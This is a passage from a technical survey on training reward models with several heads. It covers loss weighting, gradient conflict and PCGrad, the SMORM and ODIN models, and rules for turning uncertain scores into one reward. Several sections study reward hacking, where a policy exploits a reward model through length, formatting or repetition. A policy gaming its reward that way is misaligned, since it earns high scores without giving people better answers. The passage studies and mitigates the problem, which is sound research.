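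Xin and colleagues simulated many small searches over three learning rates each, and found that the choice of the three rates changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. One method can therefore appear better than another by several standard errors across seeds just because a learning rate in the search happens to suit it.

Xin and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method when they trained translation models from English into French and a second language, with French making up between 10% and 90% of the batch. GradNorm and the other adaptive methods fell on the same trade-off curve between the two languages as fixed weights, and in most runs the adaptive weights hardly moved from their initial values. Romanian was the one exception. It had only 610,000 training examples, against 41 million for French, and a fixed mix of about 30 to 70 gave the best test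 results for both languages. The adaptive methods chose nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. Disagreement labels are often similarly scarce, so this result is a reason to be wary of letting an automatic method set their weight.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) defends an even simpler method, which gives every task a weight of 1 and adds standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. None of the specialised optimisers tested consistently did better on images or simulated robot tasks. On a dataset of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the slowest optimiser took about 35 times as long per epoch as the simple method.

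The two papers disagree about Cityscapes, where the object-labelling loss is about ten times the depth loss. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive despite this imbalance, while Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave object labelling a weight below 0.2. Part of the difference may arise because Kurin and colleagues picked the best checkpoint separately for each metric, so their object-labelling and depth results could come from different points in training. A reward model with several heads has to use one checkpoint for all of them, so the stricter test of judging a single checkpoint on every metric is more relevant.

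Neither paper tested Kendall's method in its main comparisons. Kirchdorfer and colleagues did, tuning the learning rate for each method. They measured how much worse the joint network is than separate networks, as an average percentage, so lower is better. These are their Cityscapes results, as means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Weights | SegNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
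| Equal | 59.9 ± 5.0 | 5.3 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.7 |
| Best fixed | 1.9 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 4.8 ± 4.7 |
| Learned (Kendall's method) | 9.0 ± 3.0 | 0.5 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |

Fixed weights were best with SegNet, and learned weights had the better average with both ResNets. With equal weights, SegNet labelled objects slightly better than a separate network did, but the relative depth error rose from 24.5 to 76.7, which shows that one loss can dominate training and worsen results on another task. The weights mattered much less for the ResNets, which had been pretrained on other images. A reward model's backbone is also pretrained, and much larger, so poor weights may harm it less than they harmed SegNet.

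Tests since 2025 have not settled the question. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) compared equal weights with 15 alternatives, using a network that had to recognise one of two overlapping digits and redraw the other. Most of the alternatives beat equal weights, but Kendall's method was not among the eight that Gama and Grassi selected for further tests. When the two tasks were of the same kind, such as recognising both digits, equal weights did about as well as the rest. On Cityscapes, the specialised method they tracked gained a clear advantage only after they added a third task and more object classes. They nevertheless conclude that well-chosen fixed weights can compete with specialised methods.

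*AutoScale* (2025) also accepts that fixed weights often match or beat the alternatives, and tries to find good ones with less computation, within a single training run. In July 2026, *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* still described the evidence on weighting schemes as mixed. These experiments all concern images, translation or robots. They support tuning fixed weights before trying anything more complicated, but provide little evidence about how sensitive a large reward model is to its weights.

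### GRM and its one weight

GRM, a reward model that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, provides more direct evidence. It keeps the language model's original output layer as a second head and continues to train that head to generate text, so that preference training does not destroy useful features in the backbone. The standard weight on the text-generation loss is 0.01.

The effect of this value depends on another hidden choice, whether the text loss is averaged or summed over tokens. If the loss is 1.5 for each token of a 300-token answer, averaging gives a weighted text loss of 0.015, far below the initial preference loss of 0.693, while summing gives 4.5.

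Zhang and colleagues train their own model's preference head and attribute head on an unweighted sum of the two losses. They tested GRM with loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and trained all the models on 40,000 preference pairs. GRM scored between about 45 and 65 on RewardBench, always below an ordinary preference model. Their own model outperformed models trained with only one of its heads, except that its attribute head was slightly worse at a weight of 0.01 and its preference head was slightly worse at 10.

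This sweep tested a competing method, and its results conflict with GRM's published results, which Zhang and colleagues also reproduce. In the published results, with 40,000 pairs and a 2-billion-parameter backbone, the ordinary model scores 64.2 and four versions of GRM score 61.7, 66.6, 66.8 and 69.5. Across two backbones and two dataset sizes, GRM scores higher than the ordinary model in 15 of 16 results. The sweep included the standard weight of 0.01, so the weight alone cannot explain why GRM did worse in the sweep. A difference in implementation seems more likely. The wide range of scores in the sweep is still good reason to think that GRM is sensitive to its weight, but it does not show that GRM fails when the weight is well chosen.

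This sensitivity may depend partly on how much the losses conflict. Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting the next token conflicts with judging answers, while attribute ratings and preferences tend to reward the same qualities. If so, a weight ten times too large does more damage in GRM than in a model with attribute heads. A weight that is safe in one design, such as the 0.1 that Fang and colleagues use for their anchors, may therefore be a poor choice for another.

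### A tuning procedure

The joint loss is a poor guide for choosing weights, because changing a weight changes what the joint loss measures. Suppose one run uses a rating weight of 0.1 and ends with a preference loss of 0.55 and a rating loss of 1.0. Its joint loss is 0.65. Another run uses a rating weight of 1 and ends with a preference loss of 0.54 and a rating loss of 0.8, for a joint loss of 1.34. The second run is better on both heads, although its joint loss is twice as high. The following procedure uses each head's validation metric instead.

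1. Choose a metric for each head that matches its use, such as accuracy and log loss for preferences, AUROC for finding divided pairs, and squared error for each attribute. A Gaussian head needs separate checks of its mean and its variance.
2. Train a single-head model for each output and tune its learning rate. Its results show how much each head gains or loses from joint training.
3. Standardise the ratings, average each loss over the items that have the right label, and write down each dataset's share of the batch. Then measure each head's gradient at the last shared layer on a few batches, and choose starting weights that keep any one head from dominating.
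4. Vary one weight at a time in large steps, such as factors of ten, and retune the learning rate for each setting. Then search more finely around the best value.
5. Record every head's metric at every checkpoint, and choose one checkpoint for all the heads.
6. Repeat the best few settings with new random seeds. On 500 validation pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of half a point on a set of that size is weak evidence.

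The developer should decide how to trade off the metrics before looking at the results. Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on how much weight they gave each language. One adaptive method beat GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the score, but GradNorm won when both languages counted equally. For a reward model, a sensible rule might be to consider only the settings that lose at most half a point of preference accuracy, and choose the one with the best disagreement head. Averaging relative gains would be riskier, because a 20% improvement in predicting verbosity could hide a 5% loss in preference accuracy.

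Adding a dataset or changing the sampling shares changes the effective weights even if every $\lambda_j$ stays the same, so either one calls for a new search around the chosen $\lambda_j$ values.

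## How heads help or damage each other through the backbone

Loss weights set how strongly each head changes the backbone. Whether the change helps or harms the other heads depends on its direction.

### How a step on one loss changes another

Let $g_i=\nabla_\theta L_i$ be the gradient of head $i$'s loss with respect to the backbone's weights. One step of gradient descent on head $j$ alone, with learning rate $\eta$, changes those weights by $-\eta g_j$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives the effect on head $i$:

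$$L_i(\theta-\eta g_j)\approx L_i(\theta)-\eta\, g_i^\top g_j .$$

If the dot product is positive, a step that lowers head $j$'s loss also lowers head $i$'s. If it is negative, the step raises head $i$'s loss, and the two gradients are said to conflict. The formula ignores curvature, so it is reliable only for small steps. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) tested it on a model that both interprets and generates images. The predicted and observed changes in the image-understanding loss had a correlation of 0.84.

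For linear heads, we can say more about when conflict arises. Let $e_i$ be the derivative of head $i$'s loss with respect to its output, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the feature vector $h$ with respect to the backbone's weights. For a single answer, the chain rule gives $g_i=e_iJ^\top w_i$, so

$$g_i^\top g_j=e_ie_j\,w_i^\top JJ^\top w_j .$$

If $JJ^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the sign depends on the two errors and on the angle between the heads' weight vectors. If long answers in the training data were usually helpful, the weight vectors for helpfulness and verbosity will point in similar directions. When both heads score a long, thorough answer too low, correcting one error also corrects the other. But when the helpfulness head scores a padded answer too high and the verbosity head scores it too low, correcting one error makes the other worse.

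### Conflict in direction and imbalance in size

Suppose a backbone has two weights, and the gradients are $g_1=(1,0)$ for the preference loss and $g_2=(-2,1)$ for the rating loss. Their sum, $(-1,1)$, has a dot product of $-1$ with $g_1$ and 3 with $g_2$, so a step on the summed loss with learning rate $\eta$ raises the preference loss by $\eta$ and lowers the rating loss by $3\eta$.

The negative dot product is not enough to cause this. The summed step raises the preference loss only if $g_1^\top(g_1+g_2)<0$, which means

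$$\lVert g_1\rVert<-\cos\varphi\,\lVert g_2\rVert ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. Here the cosine is $-0.89$ and $g_2$ has length 2.24, so the preference gradient would need a length of at least 2, and it has a length of 1. If both gradients had length 1 and kept their directions, the summed step would lower both losses by $0.11\eta$. With two heads, a small step on the summed loss therefore harms one of them only if the gradients conflict and the other head's gradient is larger.

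Imbalance without conflict slows a head's learning but does not raise its loss. Suppose the preference head's gradient has length 1, another head's gradient is perpendicular to it with length 20, and the training program scales any combined gradient longer than 1 back to length 1. The preference loss then falls about a twentieth as fast as it would if the preference head trained alone.

### Projecting the conflict away

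Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It leaves gradients alone when their dot product is zero or positive. When the dot product is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2,\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1 .$$

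In the example, $g_1^\top g_2=-2$, so

$$g_1'=(1,0)+\tfrac25(-2,1)=(0.2,\,0.4),\qquad g_2'=(-2,1)+2\,(1,0)=(0,1).$$

The projections add up to $(0.2,1.4)$, which lowers both losses. *GTA* (2025) trains text classifiers with a supervised loss and a reinforcement learning loss. When their gradients conflict, it instead keeps only the reinforcement learning gradient. In a reward model, the preference gradient could be the one kept. The table gives the first-order change in each loss, in multiples of $\eta$.

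| Method | Combined gradient | Preference loss | Rating loss | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Sum with a rating weight of 0.45 | (0.1, 0.45) | −0.1 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Preference gradient only | (1, 0) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A suitable loss weight achieves the same kind of result as PCGrad. The PCGrad update equals $3g_1+1.4g_2$, the same as using loss weights of 3 and 1.4. Each projection adds a positive multiple of another head's gradient, so PCGrad is always equivalent to choosing new positive loss weights at every step. This makes it less surprising that Xin and colleagues matched specialised optimisers with well-chosen fixed weights.

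Following the plain sum of the heads' gradients lowers the total loss more than PCGrad does, at least for small steps. Yu and colleagues note that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own. They expect conflict to do harm when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss surface curves sharply, because a large step then improves the dominant task less than its gradient suggests and harms the other task more. Their theorem that one PCGrad step can beat an ordinary one assumes all three conditions and a sufficiently large learning rate.

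In the PCGrad paper's experiments, the method reached 71% accuracy on a set of 20 image classification tasks, while separate networks averaged 67.7%. On a simulated robot benchmark, PCGrad and separate networks both learned all ten tasks, but the separate networks needed about 2 million more samples. Ordinary joint training learned fewer than half of the tasks. Kurin and colleagues found no consistent advantage for optimisers like PCGrad, and suggest that many of them work partly as regularisers.

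With three or more heads, the order of the projections matters. Suppose PCGrad first removes the part of $g_1$ that opposes $g_2$, then the part that opposes $g_3$. If $g_2$ and $g_3$ conflict, the second projection makes $g_1$ oppose $g_2$ again. PCGrad therefore uses a random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) takes the importance of this random order as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. PCGrad also needs a separate gradient for every head, each with as many numbers as the backbone has weights.

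### Why a cosine can mislead

A developer could look for interference by recording the cosine between two heads' gradients during training, although a cosine near zero does not rule it out. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trained a language model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and question answering. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients, measured over the whole model, stayed close to zero, yet performance on mathematics later dropped. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that conflict varies widely between parts of a network, so it applied PCGrad to each part separately.

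Noise also pulls the cosine towards zero. Suppose each batch gradient is a signal of length 1 plus independent noise with nine times the signal's squared length. Two batches for the same head then have a cosine of only about 0.1, although their signals are identical. A cosine of 0.05 between two heads would then mean that their signals have a cosine of 0.5, which is substantial agreement. *Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the cosine between two objectives from the cosine between two batches of the same objective. Its two losses train one shared adapter, and this measure showed that conflict peaked in the middle and deep layers. PCGrad lowered the average conflict but left the peak in place.

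Several of these measurements come from reinforcement learning policies. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that tasks interfere considerably more in supervised training than in reinforcement learning, partly because GRPO subtracts an average from its rewards. Reward models learn from fixed labels, so they may be closer to the supervised case.

### SMORM: a preference head and an attribute head

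The main evidence that heads can help each other comes from Zhang and colleagues, who call their joint preference and attribute model SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model). It has two linear heads on a trainable backbone. Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and $a$ the ratings of an answer with features $h$. The training objective is

$$L=-\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(h_c-h_r)\big)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{ratings}}\big[\lVert W_M^\top h-a\rVert^2\big].$$

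The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. At test time, the reward can be the preference score, the mean of the attribute ratings, or the average of the two.

The researchers compared each head with a model trained on that head's labels alone. In one setup, they combined 400,000 preference pairs with GPT models' ratings of 240,000 answers, and in another, 40,000 pairs with human ratings of 20,000 answers. The table gives average scores on RewardBench.

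| Backbone and preference pairs | Preference head alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute head alone | Attribute head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Both heads' average scores improved in all four settings, but some category scores fell. On RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons (the Chat-Hard category), the attribute head's score fell from 65.1 to 61.0 in the Mistral model and from 50.0 to 48.3 in the Gemma model, both with 400,000 pairs.

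The joint models were also trained on more text than the single-head models. An attribute head trained alone on 20,000 answers was trained without the 40,000 preference pairs, so some of its gain from joint training may come from the extra data. Zhang and colleagues report tighter comparisons in an appendix, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In one, they kept ratings only for answers already in the preference data. In the others, they built the preference pairs from the ratings, so the joint model had an extra loss but no extra judgements.

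| Head and data | Alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Preference head, Skywork pairs, ratings of the same answers | 65.8 | 69.6 |
| Preference head, pairs made from UltraFeedback ratings | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| Attribute head, HelpSteer2 ratings and pairs made from them | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| Attribute head, UltraFeedback ratings and pairs made from them | 50.0 | 56.3 |

The gains are smaller than most in the first table. Three of the four single-head models barely beat guessing, which scores 50, so these comparisons show little about strong models. The gains are also uneven. On HelpSteer2, the attribute head improved from 54.2 to 73.3 on reasoning but fell from 55.8 to 50.7 on ordinary chat.

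Preference labels apparently taught the backbone to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, which training on attribute ratings alone had hardly done. The evidence comes from RM-Bench, another benchmark, which pairs answers in the same style that differ in a key fact, so both should get almost equal scores for complexity. In the attribute-only model, the difference between their complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, larger than the variance for helpfulness (0.83). Joint training with 40,000 preference pairs reduced the variance for complexity to 0.11 and raised the correct answer's average lead in helpfulness from 0.08 to 0.43.

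A preference head's effect on the other heads may also depend on how it is trained. *Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model for robots with heads for progress, success and preference. The preference head takes both videos being compared as input together. This model scored 0.948 on a measure of reward alignment, while a variant trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored 0.862. The two models differ in both loss and input, so either could explain the gap.

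### What the SMORM theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem bounds the average attribute rating $r_m$ from below by the preference score $r_s$:

$$r_m\ge c\,r_s-\varepsilon .$$

The proof assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that ratings and preferences correlate positively overall. It replaces both losses with squared errors and splits the attribute weights into a part parallel to the preference weights and a remainder, which determines $\varepsilon$. The researchers use the bound to explain why a policy trained on the preference score alone also improves on the attributes.

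But the bound can be too loose to be useful. With $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=3$, a preference score of 2 guarantees only an average rating of at least $-2$, which is already the minimum if ratings run from $-2$ to 2. The proof also takes the features as given, so the same bound would hold for two heads on a frozen backbone. The proof therefore does not show that training the heads together improves the features.

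The second theorem does claim that joint training lowers the expected squared error of both heads, given enough data. The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Adding labels can only increase it, and more information means a smaller variance. However, the theorem rules out conflict between the heads by assuming that one set of backbone weights is correct for both and that training finds it without bias.

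A model with one shared parameter shows what happens without it. Suppose the best value for head 1 differs from the best value for head 2 by $d$. Each head has $n_1$ or $n_2$ labels, and each label measures its head's best value with a noise variance of 1. Averaging all the labels gives head 1 an expected squared error of

$$\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2d^2+\frac1{n_1+n_2},$$

compared with $1/n_1$ if it uses only its own. Sharing helps when

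$$d^2<\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}.$$

When each head has 100 labels, sharing helps as long as the best values for the heads differ by less than 0.14. With 10,000 labels per head, the limit falls to 0.014. Heads that help each other when labels are scarce can therefore harm each other when labels are plentiful. A large backbone can avoid much of this harm by learning separate features for each head, so the actual limits depend on its capacity as well as the data.

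### SMORM in policy training

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SMORM resists reward hacking. In the hardest test, the reward models learned from Skywork's preference pairs, while the policy answered prompts from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. Ratings came only from answers that were also in the Skywork data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback supplied the gold scores. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, and best-of-n chose from up to 405 answers.

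With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and reward models of the same size, SMORM's gold score rose throughout both PPO and best-of-n and ended above all the alternatives. Using only the preference head's score as the reward worked about as well as averaging both heads, which suggests that much of the benefit came from better features rather than from combining two scores. Averaging separately trained preference and attribute models also raised the gold score under PPO, but in best-of-n it did worse than the ordinary preference model because the attribute model was weak.

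When the researchers used Mistral 7B for the reward models, the ordinary preference model no longer showed clear reward hacking, though SMORM still had higher gold scores. They also asked GPT-4o to compare the answers that policies trained with PPO gave to 500 prompts. The policy trained on SMORM's preference head beat the one trained on an ordinary preference model 75.7% of the time with 40,000 preference pairs and 71.3% of the time with 400,000.

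SMORM's attribute head rated the answers as training progressed. Under the ordinary preference model, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Under SMORM's preference head, all five rose. The result for SMORM's preference head is weaker evidence than the result for the ordinary model, because SMORM supplied both the reward and the ratings.

### ODIN: a head to absorb the length bias

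SMORM relies on heads that reward similar qualities. *ODIN* (2024) instead adds a second head so that the first can stop using a feature. Its quality head produces a score $r^Q$ and its length head a score $r^L$. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, so the length head can account for the annotators' preference for long answers. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens, a second loss separates the two scores:

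$$L_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big|-\rho(r^L,\ell),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. It is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third loss, $|w_Q^\top w_L|$, pushes the heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would minimise both of these extra losses, so ODIN fixes the length of each weight vector by normalisation. Policy training then uses only $r^Q$.

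The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. In 66% of the test pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
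| ODIN without the perpendicularity loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanishes, and accuracy falls by less than 1 point. But the last two columns imply that the quality head still picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs ($0.66\times0.824+0.34\times0.546$), compared with 78% for the ordinary model. When the shorter answer won, the quality head was wrong more often than right.

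One possible reason is that the correlation is computed across answers to different prompts. Suppose a batch contains answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one prompt, with scores of 1 and 2, and answers of 300 and 400 tokens to another, with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length is zero, even though the longer answer scores 1 point higher on both prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss permits this because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. Correlating the difference in score with the difference in length within each pair would fix this problem.

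ODIN still improved the policies. ODIN compared many policies trained with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler method, at similar answer lengths so that a judge's preference for long answers could not decide the result. GPT-4 rated ODIN's policies above those from an ordinary reward model at average lengths of 210 tokens or more, even when the baselines had length penalties and reward clipping. Eight students who compared selected policies also preferred ODIN's.

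In the test with Skywork pairs and Unified-Feedback prompts, however, Zhang and colleagues found that ODIN's gold score rose modestly in best-of-n but fell during PPO. They conclude that treating length as the only bias is not enough when the prompts change. This is plausible, since a policy can also exploit formatting, tone or repetition. But they implemented ODIN themselves to compare it with their own method, and they ran PPO without a KL penalty. A replication with ODIN's own training settings would show how much of the fall comes from the change of prompts.

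### Comparing the remedies

PCGrad limits conflict at each step but lets all the heads keep changing the backbone. The other remedies block some of these changes completely.

The simplest way to keep one head from damaging another through the backbone is to stop its gradient. The head still reads the backbone's features, but training treats them as constants when computing that head's gradient, so its loss updates its own weights and leaves the backbone unchanged. This protects the preference score from, for example, a disagreement head trained on few, noisy labels. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses the same method in a policy. It gives each reward its own learned prefix on a shared language model, and a branch that represents unwanted behaviour updates only its own prefix, not the shared weights.

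Freezing the backbone prevents any head's gradients from changing it. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, comes with a reward model that has a frozen backbone and one small network for each rated dimension. Freezing can greatly reduce accuracy if the backbone has never learned to judge answers. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary preference head, trained on 400,000 pairs with a frozen Gemma 2B backbone, reached 63.8% accuracy on new Unified-Feedback pairs. Training the backbone raised this to 72.1%, and joint training with the attribute head raised it to 76.0%.

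Separate adapters let each head learn its own features. If two heads share no trainable weights, neither can interfere with the other, which *DiffoR* (2026) proves for models that predict ordered categories. Heads that share some weights can still conflict in those weights. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) examined a network for game playing and planning in which some components, called experts, specialise and one serves every task. Most of the conflict occurred in the shared expert, and almost none in the others.

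| Remedy | Can a second head harm the preference head? | Can it improve the preference head's features? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | Yes, though less at each step | Yes | A separate gradient for each head |
| Stopped gradient on the second head | No | No | The second head gets features made for preferences |
| Frozen backbone | No | No | No head gets new features |
| Fully separate adapters | No | No | Additional passes through the adapted layers |

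A remedy that prevents all harm between heads also prevents the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured. A developer therefore needs to know whether a particular pair of heads help or harm each other before choosing a remedy.

### Testing each head against a single-head control

The direct test for interference between heads is to train each head alone and compare it with the same head in the joint model. Both runs should start from the same backbone and use the same labels for that head, with the same number of passes over them. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each run. If the joint head consistently does worse across several random seeds, the other heads are interfering with it.

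When the heads' labels come from different datasets, this comparison measures the combined effect of extra text and supervision. To separate the two, the developer can train only on answers that have both kinds of label, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Skywork pairs. Making preference pairs from existing ratings controls for more, because the joint model is then trained on no judgements that the control lacks.

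Stopping the second head's gradient before it reaches the backbone helps check that the comparison is sound. The preference head should then match its single-head control, apart from random variation. If it does not, the two runs differ in some other way, such as batch composition or gradient clipping that includes the second head's weights when computing the gradient norm.

Testing both models on the same pairs makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that on 2,000 test pairs, the joint model gets 165 right that the control gets wrong, and the control gets 135 right that the joint model gets wrong. The joint model leads by 1.5 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{300}/2000$, or about 0.9 points. If each model were tested on a different set of 2,000 pairs, with accuracies near 70%, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. Results for each type of prompt are also necessary, because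 an average would have hidden the 4-point loss on difficult chat comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' results.

A Gaussian reward model needs a different control because one loss trains both its mean and its variance. A model with a fixed variance serves as the control for the mean. To make a control for the variance, the developer can train a variance head on the frozen features and means of that fixed-variance model, then compare how well the two variance outputs identify pairs on which people disagree. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal a variance output that mostly tracks the mean, as in Fang and colleagues' model without anchors.

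## Turning several outputs into one reward

PPO, GRPO and best-of-n all use one number per answer, so a developer whose reward model has several heads must choose an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the heads' outputs into the reward. Two rules applied to the same outputs can rank answers differently and so lead to different policies.

### The common rules

| Rule | Formula | Usual inputs |
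|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $R=\sum_j w_j r_j$ | Ratings of separate properties |
| Prompt-dependent gating | $R=\sum_j g_j(x)\,r_j$ | Ratings of separate properties |
| Minimum | $R=\min_k r_k$ | Several preference heads |
| Mean minus spread | $R=\mu-ks$ or $R=\mu-\lambda s^2$ | A mean and a standard deviation $s$ |
| Low quantile | $R=F^{-1}(q)$, for example $q=0.1$ | A predicted distribution $F$ |
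| Discarding | $R=\mu$ if the uncertainty is below a threshold, otherwise no reward or a low one | A mean and an uncertainty |

In a weighted sum, a head's influence depends on its weight and on how much its output varies between answers to the same prompt. If the preference score has a standard deviation of 3 and the correctness rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, equal weights give the preference head six times as much influence. Gating, as in ArmoRM, lets the weights change with the prompt. With either method, a high rating on one property can make up for a low rating on another unless the developer adds a constraint.

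Taking the minimum suits preference heads that all estimate the same quantity. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the policy cannot exploit an overestimate if at least one ensemble member does not share it. The paper also warns that such a cautious rule can reduce performance. The rule becomes more cautious as heads are added. If the heads have independent normal errors with mean zero and the same standard deviation, the lowest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true value with three heads, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

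The heads also need a common zero point, because a head that scores every answer 5 points lower than the others may always provide the minimum. Subtracting each head's average score over several answers to the same prompt removes these offsets.

Suppose a policy drafts a legal letter in English and in Finnish. Five heads score the English draft between 1.0 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.1. They score the Finnish draft 3.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.0, with a mean of 1.5. If the reward is the mean, the Finnish draft scores higher. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean lowers the Finnish score to 0.36, and taking the minimum lowers it to 0, so the English draft scores higher under both of these rules.

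For a normal distribution, the 10% quantile is $\mu-1.28s$, so the quantile rule is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The two rules differ when the distribution is skewed or has two peaks. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) learns distributions that can have these shapes. It models aleatoric uncertainty, so a low quantile reflects what the least satisfied readers might think, not what the model has failed to learn.

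A developer can discard an uncertain answer by dropping it from the batch, which gives the policy no signal about it, or by lowering its reward, which pushes the policy away from it. Lou and colleagues lowered the reward when uncertainty was above a threshold.

### An effective reward for an uncertain score

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what single number should replace the score when a reward model predicts a distribution $p(r)$ for each answer. Their pessimistic version imagines an adversary who may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence between the two:

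$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

The adversary's best choice shifts probability towards low rewards:

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Taking the logarithm of $Q^*/p$ gives $-r/\beta-\log C$, so the cost term equals $-\mathbb E_{Q^*}[r]-\beta\log C$. The expected reward cancels, which leaves

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

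If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, we can find the expectation by completing the square in the exponent:

$$-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2s^2}-\frac r\beta=-\frac{(r-\mu+s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}-\frac\mu\beta+\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the exponent of another normal density, which integrates to 1 with its usual constant. The expectation is therefore $e^{-\mu/\beta+s^2/2\beta^2}$, and

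$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is $0.25/0.2=1.25$. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. Subtracting 1.25 from the reward therefore makes this factor $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000, times smaller than it would be for an equally good answer without uncertainty.

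The penalty in the example is severe partly because the same $\beta$ sets the KL penalty in policy training and limits the adversary. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both for simplicity and note that the two need not be equal. If the adversary's value were 0.5, the penalty in the example would be 0.25.

They also derive the opposite correction. If we treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal and average it over the possible rewards, Bayes' rule gives

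$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

which for a normal distribution is $\mu+s^2/2\beta$. The same uncertainty now adds 1.25. A developer who maximises the expected reward minus the usual KL penalty gets neither correction, since averaging $r$ over $p$ leaves only $\mu$. So the mathematics alone does not favour pessimism. The case for it depends on an empirical claim, that the reward model's means tend to be too high where its uncertainty is large, especially on answers that the policy has learned to produce because they score well.

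### Which rules the formula recovers

In 2024, Coste and colleagues introduced three rules for combining the rewards from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues recover all three from the pessimistic formula. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula gives the third rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

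They illustrate this with ten ensemble members, eight of which score an answer highly and two poorly. If the high scores are 1 and the low scores are $-1$, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the approximation is far below $-1$, the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could produce such a value.

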